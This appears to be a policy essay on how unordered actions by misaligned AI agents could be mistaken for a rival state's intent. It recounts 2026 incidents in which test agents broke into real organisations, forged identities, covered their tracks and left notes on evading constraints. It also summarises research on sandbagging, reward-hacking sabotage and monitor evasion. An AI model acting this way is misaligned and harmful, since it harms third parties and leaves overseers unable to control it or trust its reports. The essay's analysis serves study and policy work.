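# When a misaligned AI's action is mistaken for a rival state's intent

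## What states read into each other's actions

Governments cannot observe one another's intentions, so they infer them from speeches, troop movements, intercepted messages and, after an incident, the damage done. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision, can make these inferences less reliable because it can do damage that nobody chose. A rival government may then mistake the agent's action for a state's decision.

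Suppose states A and B are in a military standoff, and an AI agent run by a company in A breaks into the control systems of B's power grid and disables part of it. Nobody in A's government or at the company ordered this, and for the first hours nobody in A knows about it. B's leaders know that part of their country has no electricity, that the intrusion seems to come from A, and that A's forces are on alert. They have to decide what the outage means before they know much more.

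State A is here the *originating state*, the one whose forces, agencies or companies run the AI system, and State B is the *observer*. The intrusion is an *unordered act* because neither A's government nor the system's developer instructed or approved it. If A's government had ordered or knowingly approved it, it would be a *state-directed act*. If B takes the outage as evidence of what A's government intends, the outage is a *false signal*. The power grid example has a precedent in *Putin and Xi plot sanction resistance* (Kine, 2024), which quotes Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security staffer, on the danger that a civilian AI system might accidentally do something disastrous, such as "shutting down electricity grids".

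### Signals and indices

The best vocabulary for B's problem comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, whose book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) divides states' evidence about each other into signals and indices. A signal is something a state sends in order to be read, and sending it may take little effort. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises an index as behaviour that would take too much to fake, or is too much a part of what the actor is. An ambassador's assurance that no attack is coming is a signal, and a state about to attack would give the same assurance. Field hospitals moving up to the border are an index, which the other side believes largely because nobody put them there as a message.

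An index depends on the observer's belief that one thing accompanies another. B learns something from the field hospitals only because it believes that armies move them when they expect casualties. A government can exploit that belief by putting up the tents without the beds, a kind of manipulation that Jervis also examined. An act that nobody ordered can mislead B without anyone trying to deceive it, so in Jervis's terms this kind of false signal is a false index. B believes that a competent attack on a power grid requires a decision, because someone has to pick the target, find a way in and cut the power. Until recently that was always a person, usually working for somebody else, so B reads the outage as an index of A's intent. The act looks skilled and hostile, and B finds it convincing because nobody seems to have staged it for B to see.

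The political scientist Yarhi-Milo also argues that personal biases and organisational interests shape which indicators observers find credible, so she expects a state's political leaders and its intelligence services to differ. B's leaders and its intelligence services may well interpret the outage differently.

Later theorists used terms from economics to recast Jervis's distinction as one between cheap talk and costly signals. *Cheap talk* is a statement that a guilty sender can make as easily as an innocent one. If a man selling a used car swears that it runs perfectly, that is cheap talk, because the owner of a wreck can swear the same. A *costly signal* is an act that is easier for one type of sender than for another, which separates the two types. The seller sends a costly signal if he offers to pay for all repairs in the first year, because the promise costs him little if the car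 is sound and a great deal if it isn't. The signal depends on that difference, so a gesture equally ruinous for honest and dishonest sellers wouldn't help the buyer tell them apart.

In the standard account, which James Fearon set out in 1997, a state can make a signal costly in two ways. It can sink costs by spending something now that it will never get back. Mobilising troops is the usual example, though a mixed one. Or it can tie its hands so that backing down later will be costly, as a leader does by making a public pledge. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reviews this account and adds instalment costs, which the state will incur in future whatever happens (such as the upkeep of a foreign base), and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can offset by doing what it promised. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible than a free one even when they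 were low, while under the other three mechanisms only high costs did. This is discouraging for A, because its first move after the outage will presumably be a denial, which is only words.

Snyder treats indices and costly signals as much the same thing, and for most purposes they are. But an index, unlike a costly signal, doesn't need a sender who chose to bear a cost. A model in which every move comes from a player with a purpose doesn't obviously account for the outage. If B's analysts reason with such a model, they will assume that some player caused it on purpose.

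### Kinds of escalation

How much B's mistake matters depends on *crisis stability* at the time, which is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first or in haste. Stability is low when either government thinks it will lose the means to respond if it waits. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) discusses a related idea, the ability of states to get through a crisis without a dispute escalating to nuclear use, and argues that states endanger it when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early on. The argument is about nuclear commanders, but some of it plausibly applies to any system that can act across a border before its government has decided what to do.

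*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by analysts at the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. So if B regards its grid as a threshold, A has crossed it, whatever A thinks.

The RAND analysts describe three mechanisms. *Deliberate* escalation is a step that a state takes knowing that it could or will escalate the conflict. In the First World War, for example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy. *Inadvertent* escalation, whose causes the political scientist Barry Posen studied in the 1980s, comes from steps that one side takes on purpose without expecting the other to see them as escalatory. In 1950 China intervened in Korea after United Nations forces drove into the North, having dismissed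 the possibility that it would. Historians long placed the Chinese threshold for intervening near the Yalu river, but Chinese records later suggested that it had been the 38th parallel, well to the south. *Accidental* escalation follows from events that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

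*Unauthorised* escalation, in which someone under a state's command acts without orders or against them, is harder to classify. The shot that opened the fighting at Lexington in 1775 may be an example, since neither commander ordered it, though nobody knows who fired. RAND's analysts count such acts as accidental escalation, even when troops knowingly disregard what their leaders want. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research lists unauthorised use as a separate path to nuclear use, and Peczeli (2023) adopts that list in *How do non state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict*. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) classes "unauthorized engagement" by autonomous systems as inadvertent. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), uncrewed nuclear delivery platforms that slip out of control could lead to "accidental or inadvertent escalation", which leaves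 the category open.

These categories fit the outage poorly because they sort acts by what a decision-maker knew and wanted, and no decision-maker was behind it. The outage was not deliberate on A's part. It was not inadvertent either, since A took no step on purpose, unless one counts its earlier willingness to let companies run such agents with little oversight. "Accidental" describes A's side well but B's side badly. A navigation error has no aim, and an investigator can often trace it to a faulty instrument or a lost crew. The agent, however, found a way in, chose a target and reached it, so its traces look like those of a plan because, in a sense, there was one. "Unauthorised" is the closest term, since it means purposeful action without orders, but it presupposes a human subordinate, not a program, who had orders to break and whom the state can arrest and put on trial.

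How escalation is classified matters because each type calls for a different remedy. RAND's analysts prescribe deterrence for deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds for inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and rules of engagement for accidents. If B responds to the outage with a threat meant to prevent another, it is trying to deter a decision that A never made. The threat may frighten A into supervising its companies better, but the same analysts warn that measures to deter deliberate escalation can make accidents that provoke escalation more likely.

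### Misalignment, and what it is not

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developers and operators want, even if it does so very capably. *Covert misalignment* is when the system also hides this from the people who run it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown, and concludes that loss of control is an urgent policy issue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control strictly, as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. The outage does not require a failure that severe. A one-night lapse in control would be enough, and the company might regain control of the agent by morning.

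In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the solution to a test they were working on. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the incident as a sign that AI capabilities are outgrowing the means of controlling them (CNAS 2026). It also cited a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's internal constraints. That is close to covert misalignment in practice. When an AI is covertly misaligned, A's government knows hardly more about its behavior than B's does, so A can truthfully deny having given an order and still be unable to explain what happened.

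Several other events would look much like the outage to B but differ in who decided to cause the harm. If a third state hijacks A's agent and turns it on the grid, the third state gave the order, not A. If a criminal in A uses an AI system to extort money from B's electricity company, the system is following its user's instructions and the hostile intent is the criminal's. If an official in A tells the agent to disable the grid and it does, the fault lies in the order, not the agent, and B is right to blame A.

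The mistake can also come entirely from the observer's own analysis. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a CNN report that the US military prepared in spring 2026 to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". China's AI systems had taken no action in that case.

### Who has raised the worry

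Xiao Qian, deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that one underappreciated danger is that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent", because governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. In *Beyond the AI Race*, published the same month, Xiao adds that a rival could mistake an unintended output for "a strategic signal", and that the speed of AI systems leaves less time to check. By September, Xiao was also warning about something very like the outage. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) says that the other side could easily interpret an "unintended AI-enabled cyber action" as deliberate and might retaliate, and it proposes emergency contact points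 between the two governments.

Xiao's category covers more than acts nobody ordered. It includes false warnings and misclassifications, which are errors of perception, and it mostly concerns failures, whereas a misaligned agent may be succeeding at something. None of the three essays gives a case in which a government mistook an AI's action for a rival's intent. They argue for cooperation between China and the United States, and the danger of such a mistake is one of their reasons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, includes Xiao in a survey of expert views. It cautions that these views do not reflect official Chinese policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

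Americans had described the same predicament earlier. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagined a US autonomous system malfunctioning in the South China Sea and American commanders wanting the Chinese military to know that nobody intended its actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that military systems operate where "errors can be interpreted as deliberate actions", and that escalation can begin without an AI deciding to start a war.

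In an autumn 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, *US v China*, Cory Alpert asked what would follow if an AI system started a war that no one wanted. He was writing after news broke, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Australia is an American ally and has good reason to accept an innocent explanation. Even a rival's press can accept one. Yang's *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, described the Hugging Face intrusion as an attack "with no human direction". But the target there was a company, nobody was in a standoff, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within days, none of which is true for State B.

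Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response, and says that one may start with a technical failure or a government's decision. None of these phases is named for the judgment B must make between the effect and the response. When nobody ordered the act, most of the danger is in that judgment. The outage is easier to follow as four different steps. The first is the act, in which the agent does something without orders. The second is the reading, which depends on *attribution*, B's judgment of which machine, operator and decision-maker are behind the act. The third is B's response, which follows from that reading and which A must interpret in turn. The last is the correction, A's attempt to show that it gave no order, which is most useful if it reaches B before B responds.

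## How an AI system comes to act without orders

The agent could have come to cut off B's electricity in three ways. It could have overreached, doing something nobody wanted in order to finish a task it had been given. It could have had its own aim and hidden it from the company that ran it. Or it could have planted evidence to frame A. Overreach harmed real organisations several times in 2026. The evidence for hidden aims comes almost entirely from tests, and an AI system that frames a state is so far only hypothetical.

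### Overreach

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began to search its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill in which the model must break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

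In one incident, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the mock target, found the real company and attacked it in four runs, taking credentials and accessing a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and one leaked credentials that the model then used against a security company. In the last incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

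These models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read what led to each act. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. The research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

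In July Anthropic took this reasoning largely at face value and thought the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By 9 September it had changed its mind. Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with the evidence altered. When they showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model in the incident had clearly recognised about 1%. The researchers also planted stronger signs that the target was real when the model was about to commit to the package. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went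 ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet deterred it from uploading the package there.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done. In one experiment, researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A standing order to leave B's grid alone might also become less effective as the AI takes more turns.

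The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a worse incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, whereas in the earlier case a connection had been left open by mistake. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

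In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people, hoping they would run them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence at a hard task. Faulty instructions sometimes made the task harder, but some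 agents did the same with correct instructions.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports overreach in nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five. Anthropic's search found a far lower rate, six in 141,006 runs, but those runs were mixed, while all of AISI's combined an open connection with a difficult task and no filters. Anthropic later simulated an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Overreach seems to be rare in general but common under particular conditions, and those conditions can arise by accident. B's outage might happen just because a company in A tested its agent on a mock power grid, gave the mock utility the same name as a real one in B, and forgot to close the network.

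### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Headlines called the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion rogue, but specialists disputed the word. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, in Scientific American, quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejects it because he thinks the agent did what OpenAI asked, though by cheating. The security writer Bruce Schneier prefers to compare such agents to genies. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from the prompt AISI published that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects because she thinks talk of autonomy lets the company escape blame for neglecting basic engineering.

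Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also accepts the word, because no human knew of or approved the intrusion. It adds that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, where someone could ultimately have shut them down.

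Schneier's genie comparison fits the AISI agents, whose instructions did not forbid them to deceive people online. It fits Mythos 5's earlier run less well, because the model had written that its plan was surely not the intended solution. But much of this argument is about blame, and B first needs to know whether anyone in A decided to attack. Nobody ordered the intrusions, whatever one calls the agents. Khlaaf's objection still matters to A, because "our machine went rogue" will sound like an excuse if the company's carelessness made the intrusions possible. B could fairly hold A responsible for carelessness and still conclude that A had not meant to attack.

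### A hidden aim

AISI's agent deceived an outsider to complete the task it had been given, which falls short of covert misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the summer's incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) and thinks the agents were intent on completing their tasks and had no broader goal. The nearest thing to a hidden aim outside of tests is the reported case of the OpenAI agent that left notes for later versions of itself.

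The test results are more worrying. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025, put models in situations that gave them a reason to withhold or distort information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of cases across 26 evaluations. In one, o3 read that a model would not be released if it did too well on a chemistry test, and it deliberately gave wrong answers. Further training cut the rate to 0.4%, though this may be partly because the model recognised more often that it was being tested.

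Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) studies how such behaviour can start. Reward hacking means earning high marks in training without doing the task properly. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat at coding exercises and then trained it on exercises where cheating earned high marks. The model learned to cheat. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheats, it also tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

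Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment conducted that year. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which a model had exploited or could exploit. In simulations based partly on incidents from that summer, the model broke out of its confines, attacked imaginary outside companies and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not go nearly as far. The altered model's aim was to get high scores, which is narrow and hardly political, but it was enough to set the model against its overseers.

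The Mythos 5 incident also shows a hint of concealment. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the run to ask whether the model might be doing real harm, the model admitted the possibility 13% of the time. It did so 27% of the time when researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic cautions that the effect is not large.

Outside reviewers have not been able to rule out hidden aims in the models that companies use and sell. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR (2026) found several of the supporting claims weak, and based some of its confidence on the model's weeks in public use without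 a major incident. In January, an early version of the model had broken into outsiders' systems during a test, which Anthropic did not discover until August.

By October METR was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought the risk probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto what they published, though it removed nothing. If reviewers on good terms with a developer can't rule out a hidden aim, A's government has no basis for assuring B that there wasn't one.

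### Forged evidence and catalytic war

Cold War strategists used the term *catalytic war* for a war between two powers that a third party sets off. The standard example was a small nuclear power firing a missile at one superpower, hoping it would blame the other, though few countries had the means to try this in the 1960s. The plan works only if the victim can't tell who fired, already has a suspect in mind and feels it must respond quickly.

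James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, extended the idea in *"Catalytic Nuclear War" in the Age of Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2021). He argues that AI gives many more third parties, including non-state groups, the means to start such a war, because they no longer need a missile. A forged video of a leader, false data in a warning system or a cyberattack made to look like a rival's might be enough. In Johnson's argument, a human still orders the act, as when a third state hijacks A's agent.

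In the purely artificial version, the AI system is itself the third party. Its aim might be, for example, to avoid being shut down, and two governments that are threatening each other are unlikely to cooperate against it. This requires a lasting hidden aim, for which there is little evidence, as well as a long plan and a good understanding of how governments think. None of the tests above measured anything like this. There is more evidence for the individual skills, since AISI's agent invented people and removed traces of its activity. But it failed to fool a software maintainer, and an intelligence service would be much harder to fool.

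Forgery would leave A in a worse position than the other two routes would. If an agent overreaches or acts on a hidden aim, the company in A that ran it has records of what it did. If an agent running outside A frames A, then A has no such records to show.

### The resemblance to an intelligence operation

B's analysts will compare the intrusion with others they have seen, and several features of these incidents would lead them to suspect a foreign intelligence service.

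Skill is the least reliable of these. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, but the intrusions that Anthropic found in July needed only basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Persistence is more striking. Each run in Anthropic's assessment involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run. When it needed an email account and the providers required a phone number, it tried to find money to buy one, failed, and kept going until it found a provider that didn't require one. A thief would probably have looked for an easier victim, but Mythos 5 was trying to finish one particular exercise, so switching to another victim would not have helped.

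The Claude models in Anthropic's own tests hid nothing, but the agent in AISI's test used false names and an anonymity network, as criminals and spies also do.

The choice of target may mislead analysts most. Mythos 5 got into a security company because the company's scanner happened to install the package, and the model had no information that the company existed. To an investigator, though, a firm that protects other firms looks like a target that a foreign intelligence service would choose. The attempt on the open-source project has an even closer parallel in the back door that an engineer discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool built into many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably invented, pressed the maintainer to hand over some control. Many security researchers suspected a state.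 AISI's agent also pressed a maintainer through invented accounts, within four days and for the sake of a test.

### When the system belongs to armed forces or spies

AISI is part of the British government, so a foreign intelligence service that managed to trace the attack on the open-source project would have traced it to a government computer in Britain. The true explanation, that a test had gone wrong, is also what a guilty government might say. It would probably be even harder to believe from armed forces or an intelligence service, because attacks are part of their work and not part of AISI's.

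Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider agents that plan and carry out cyber operations with no human in control. They knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed one, but they expect states to build such agents and, for fear of falling behind, to field them before testing them fully. They also expect states to aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services is a strong means of coercion. A military agent that overreached would therefore already have the tools and access to do severe damage.

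A military agent might also be harder to stop. If it could copy itself across many networks, A could not end the attack by switching off a computer, even to prove its good faith. This is a projection, and Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a large model in pieces on scattered machines would be slow and difficult. They answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to do much harm by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that could not adapt but did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017.

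War would probably add to the pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that governments short of time and people may field less well-aligned systems and give them more access and autonomy. The paper calls this its most speculative argument, and notes that armed forces also value predictable systems, which gives them a reason not to do so. It is more certain that military systems would differ from public ones in their safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. A cyber command can hardly put a filter against hacking on a system it built to hack, so its agents would be more like the test models than the public ones.

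Military ownership also makes it harder to distinguish an unordered act from a state-directed one. Suppose A's cyber command told its agent to get into B's grid and wait there in case of war, and the agent then cut the power on its own. A would have ordered the break-in but not the outage. B might find genuine evidence of the order to break in, and A could not explain the outage honestly without admitting that it gave that order.

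## Tracing an AI's action to whoever decided on it

To attribute the outage, B's investigators need to find out which machine the intrusion came from, who was operating it, which organisation the operator worked for, and who decided to cut the power. Ordinarily, identifying the organisation more or less settles who decided. But when an AI agent acts without orders, B can identify the machine, the operator and the organisation correctly and still be wrong about who decided to cut the power.

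### From the machine to the decision

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into levels. Technical investigators establish how the intruder got in. Operational analysts add other intelligence and work out what kind of attack it was and who could have mounted it. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow with each level. Forensic evidence can establish how someone broke in, but any explanation of the motive is a hypothesis, and the attacker's code rarely reveals the motive.

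One of their examples shows how investigators usually trace a machine to a government. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike was following an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration records led him to a man called Chen Ping, and photographs in Chen's online album led him to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing. The evidence they describe includes no order to attack anyone, but it hardly needed one, since a man who works for an army unit and breaks into foreign networks is probably doing it for the army.

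That last step infers an employer's intent from an employee's actions. This works for people because employees mostly do at work what their employers want, but it works less well for an AI agent. The company in A owns the agent, pays for its computing and gave it a task, so the records will connect the outage to the company and the company to A. They won't show that any person chose the outage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, describes this as a shift from asking "who?" to asking "what?" It lists several possible answers: the system was misaligned, a person had hijacked it, it was working normally in unusual conditions, or somebody was staging AI behaviour for commercial reasons.

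Rid and Buchanan allowed for damage that nobody intended. They wrote that a cyber attack causing a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. But all three explanations assume a human attacker, and B's analysts would also have to consider that an AI agent might have cut the power for reasons of its own.

Even before computers, states could know who carried out an attack without knowing who decided on it. After Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, Austria-Hungary had him in custody but still had to judge whether he was an agent of the Serbian state.

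### The Hugging Face intrusion by date

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is unusually well documented, because the victim and the agents' owner both published detailed accounts and outside researchers examined some of the records.

OpenAI had warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking exercise called ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They rebuilt the store, and the exercises resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to reach the internet through the store.

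Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Early that morning, agents tricked Hugging Face's live systems into disclosing passwords and keys, and in the afternoon they began running their own commands there. They then went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

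Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much a competent victim can learn in three days. The company knew how the intruder had got in and which credentials it had reached, and it had separated the real damage from decoy activity. It had also recognised that an autonomous AI system had run the whole operation, probably using a framework built for security research. It didn't know which model was involved or who was running it. It wrongly supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model without any. Most of the agents ran on an OpenAI prototype that was never meant for release, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, as it would have reported any other.

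On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to begin shutting down the exercises, though they still did not suspect that the exercises were connected to the breach. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they wrote to Hugging Face so that the company could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was the source. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

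By then, Hugging Face's own evidence included the network name of OpenAI's software store. This identified the machine, but the two companies still had to talk to make sense of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that the evidence about an agent is split between the victim and the company that runs the model. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it. The company has records of the account but can't easily tell which of its many sessions did the harm.

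### Where the accounts differ

The companies give different dates for the attack, but the dates are consistent once its stages are separated. Hugging Face's first notice mentions a weekend. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by skybrian on a discussion site, quotes the company's later report, which gives about two and a half days inside its infrastructure but counts actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's account starts on 8 July. The agents got onto the internet that day, spent two days gathering credentials and working from someone else's sandbox, and were inside Hugging Face's live systems from early on 11 July until the 13th.

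Accounts of the number of attackers also differed. Hugging Face, which could see the traffic but not how many agents were producing it, described a single autonomous agent working through many short-lived environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

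OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. METR found that they could already work out the secret codes that counted as answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. METR's account is probably closer to the truth because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, although its researchers relied on AI tools to read much of that material and describe those tools as often unreliable. B would have to infer a motive without any of this evidence.

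It is harder to check when OpenAI knew. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed this as an open question in late July. OpenAI answered it on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and gave more detail in its report of 26 August. METR published its findings the same day, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at events up to 13 July. Readers depend largely on OpenAI's word for what it knew before the exchange of 20 July. Hugging Face had little reason to doubt OpenAI's account, but a rival government would have more.

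### An owner that does not know

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July. For those nine days, OpenAI knew less about the attack than Hugging Face did, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. Hugging Face's notice was public for the last four of those days. Anthropic took months to notice its January incident.

Between states, this ignorance matters more than anything else in the case. A government that launches a missile by mistake can expect its officers to report it, and can then telephone the other side. State A can't warn B about an intrusion that nobody in A has noticed, and it can't usefully deny one either. A's foreign minister could truthfully announce on the first day that A's government ordered no attack. But if the minister added, sincerely, that no system in A was involved, the claim would be false, and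 A would have to withdraw it when the company found its records. Even an innocent question could do harm. OpenAI's message of 17 July was what a worried customer would naturally send, but if A had asked B whether the outage affected A's embassy and then admitted three days later that the agent came from A, B might well remember the question as a ruse.

A's government learns of the act only after the company has noticed it, understood it and decided to report it. Forlini could not establish when the FBI heard about the Hugging Face intrusion.

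If B's leaders think the outage is the start of an attack, they may believe they have only hours, rather than nine days, to protect their forces or respond. Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact as supplier and customer, and both gained from finding the cause. Rival governments in a standoff would have neither advantage.

A government has means that Hugging Face lacked, such as spies and intercepted communications. Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution, though it remains tedious work. But faster attribution could make B's mistake worse. If B's intelligence service already watches networks in A, it may trace the intrusion to the company by the first evening, long before the company can explain it. B would then know which organisation the intrusion came from, but would have no evidence against the assumption that the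 organisation intended it.

Owners can shorten their part of the delay by monitoring their AIs. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. It estimates, in hindsight, that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such a system would help in a crisis only if the company in A had a similar monitor and somebody in its government to call.

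### Recognising an intruder by habit

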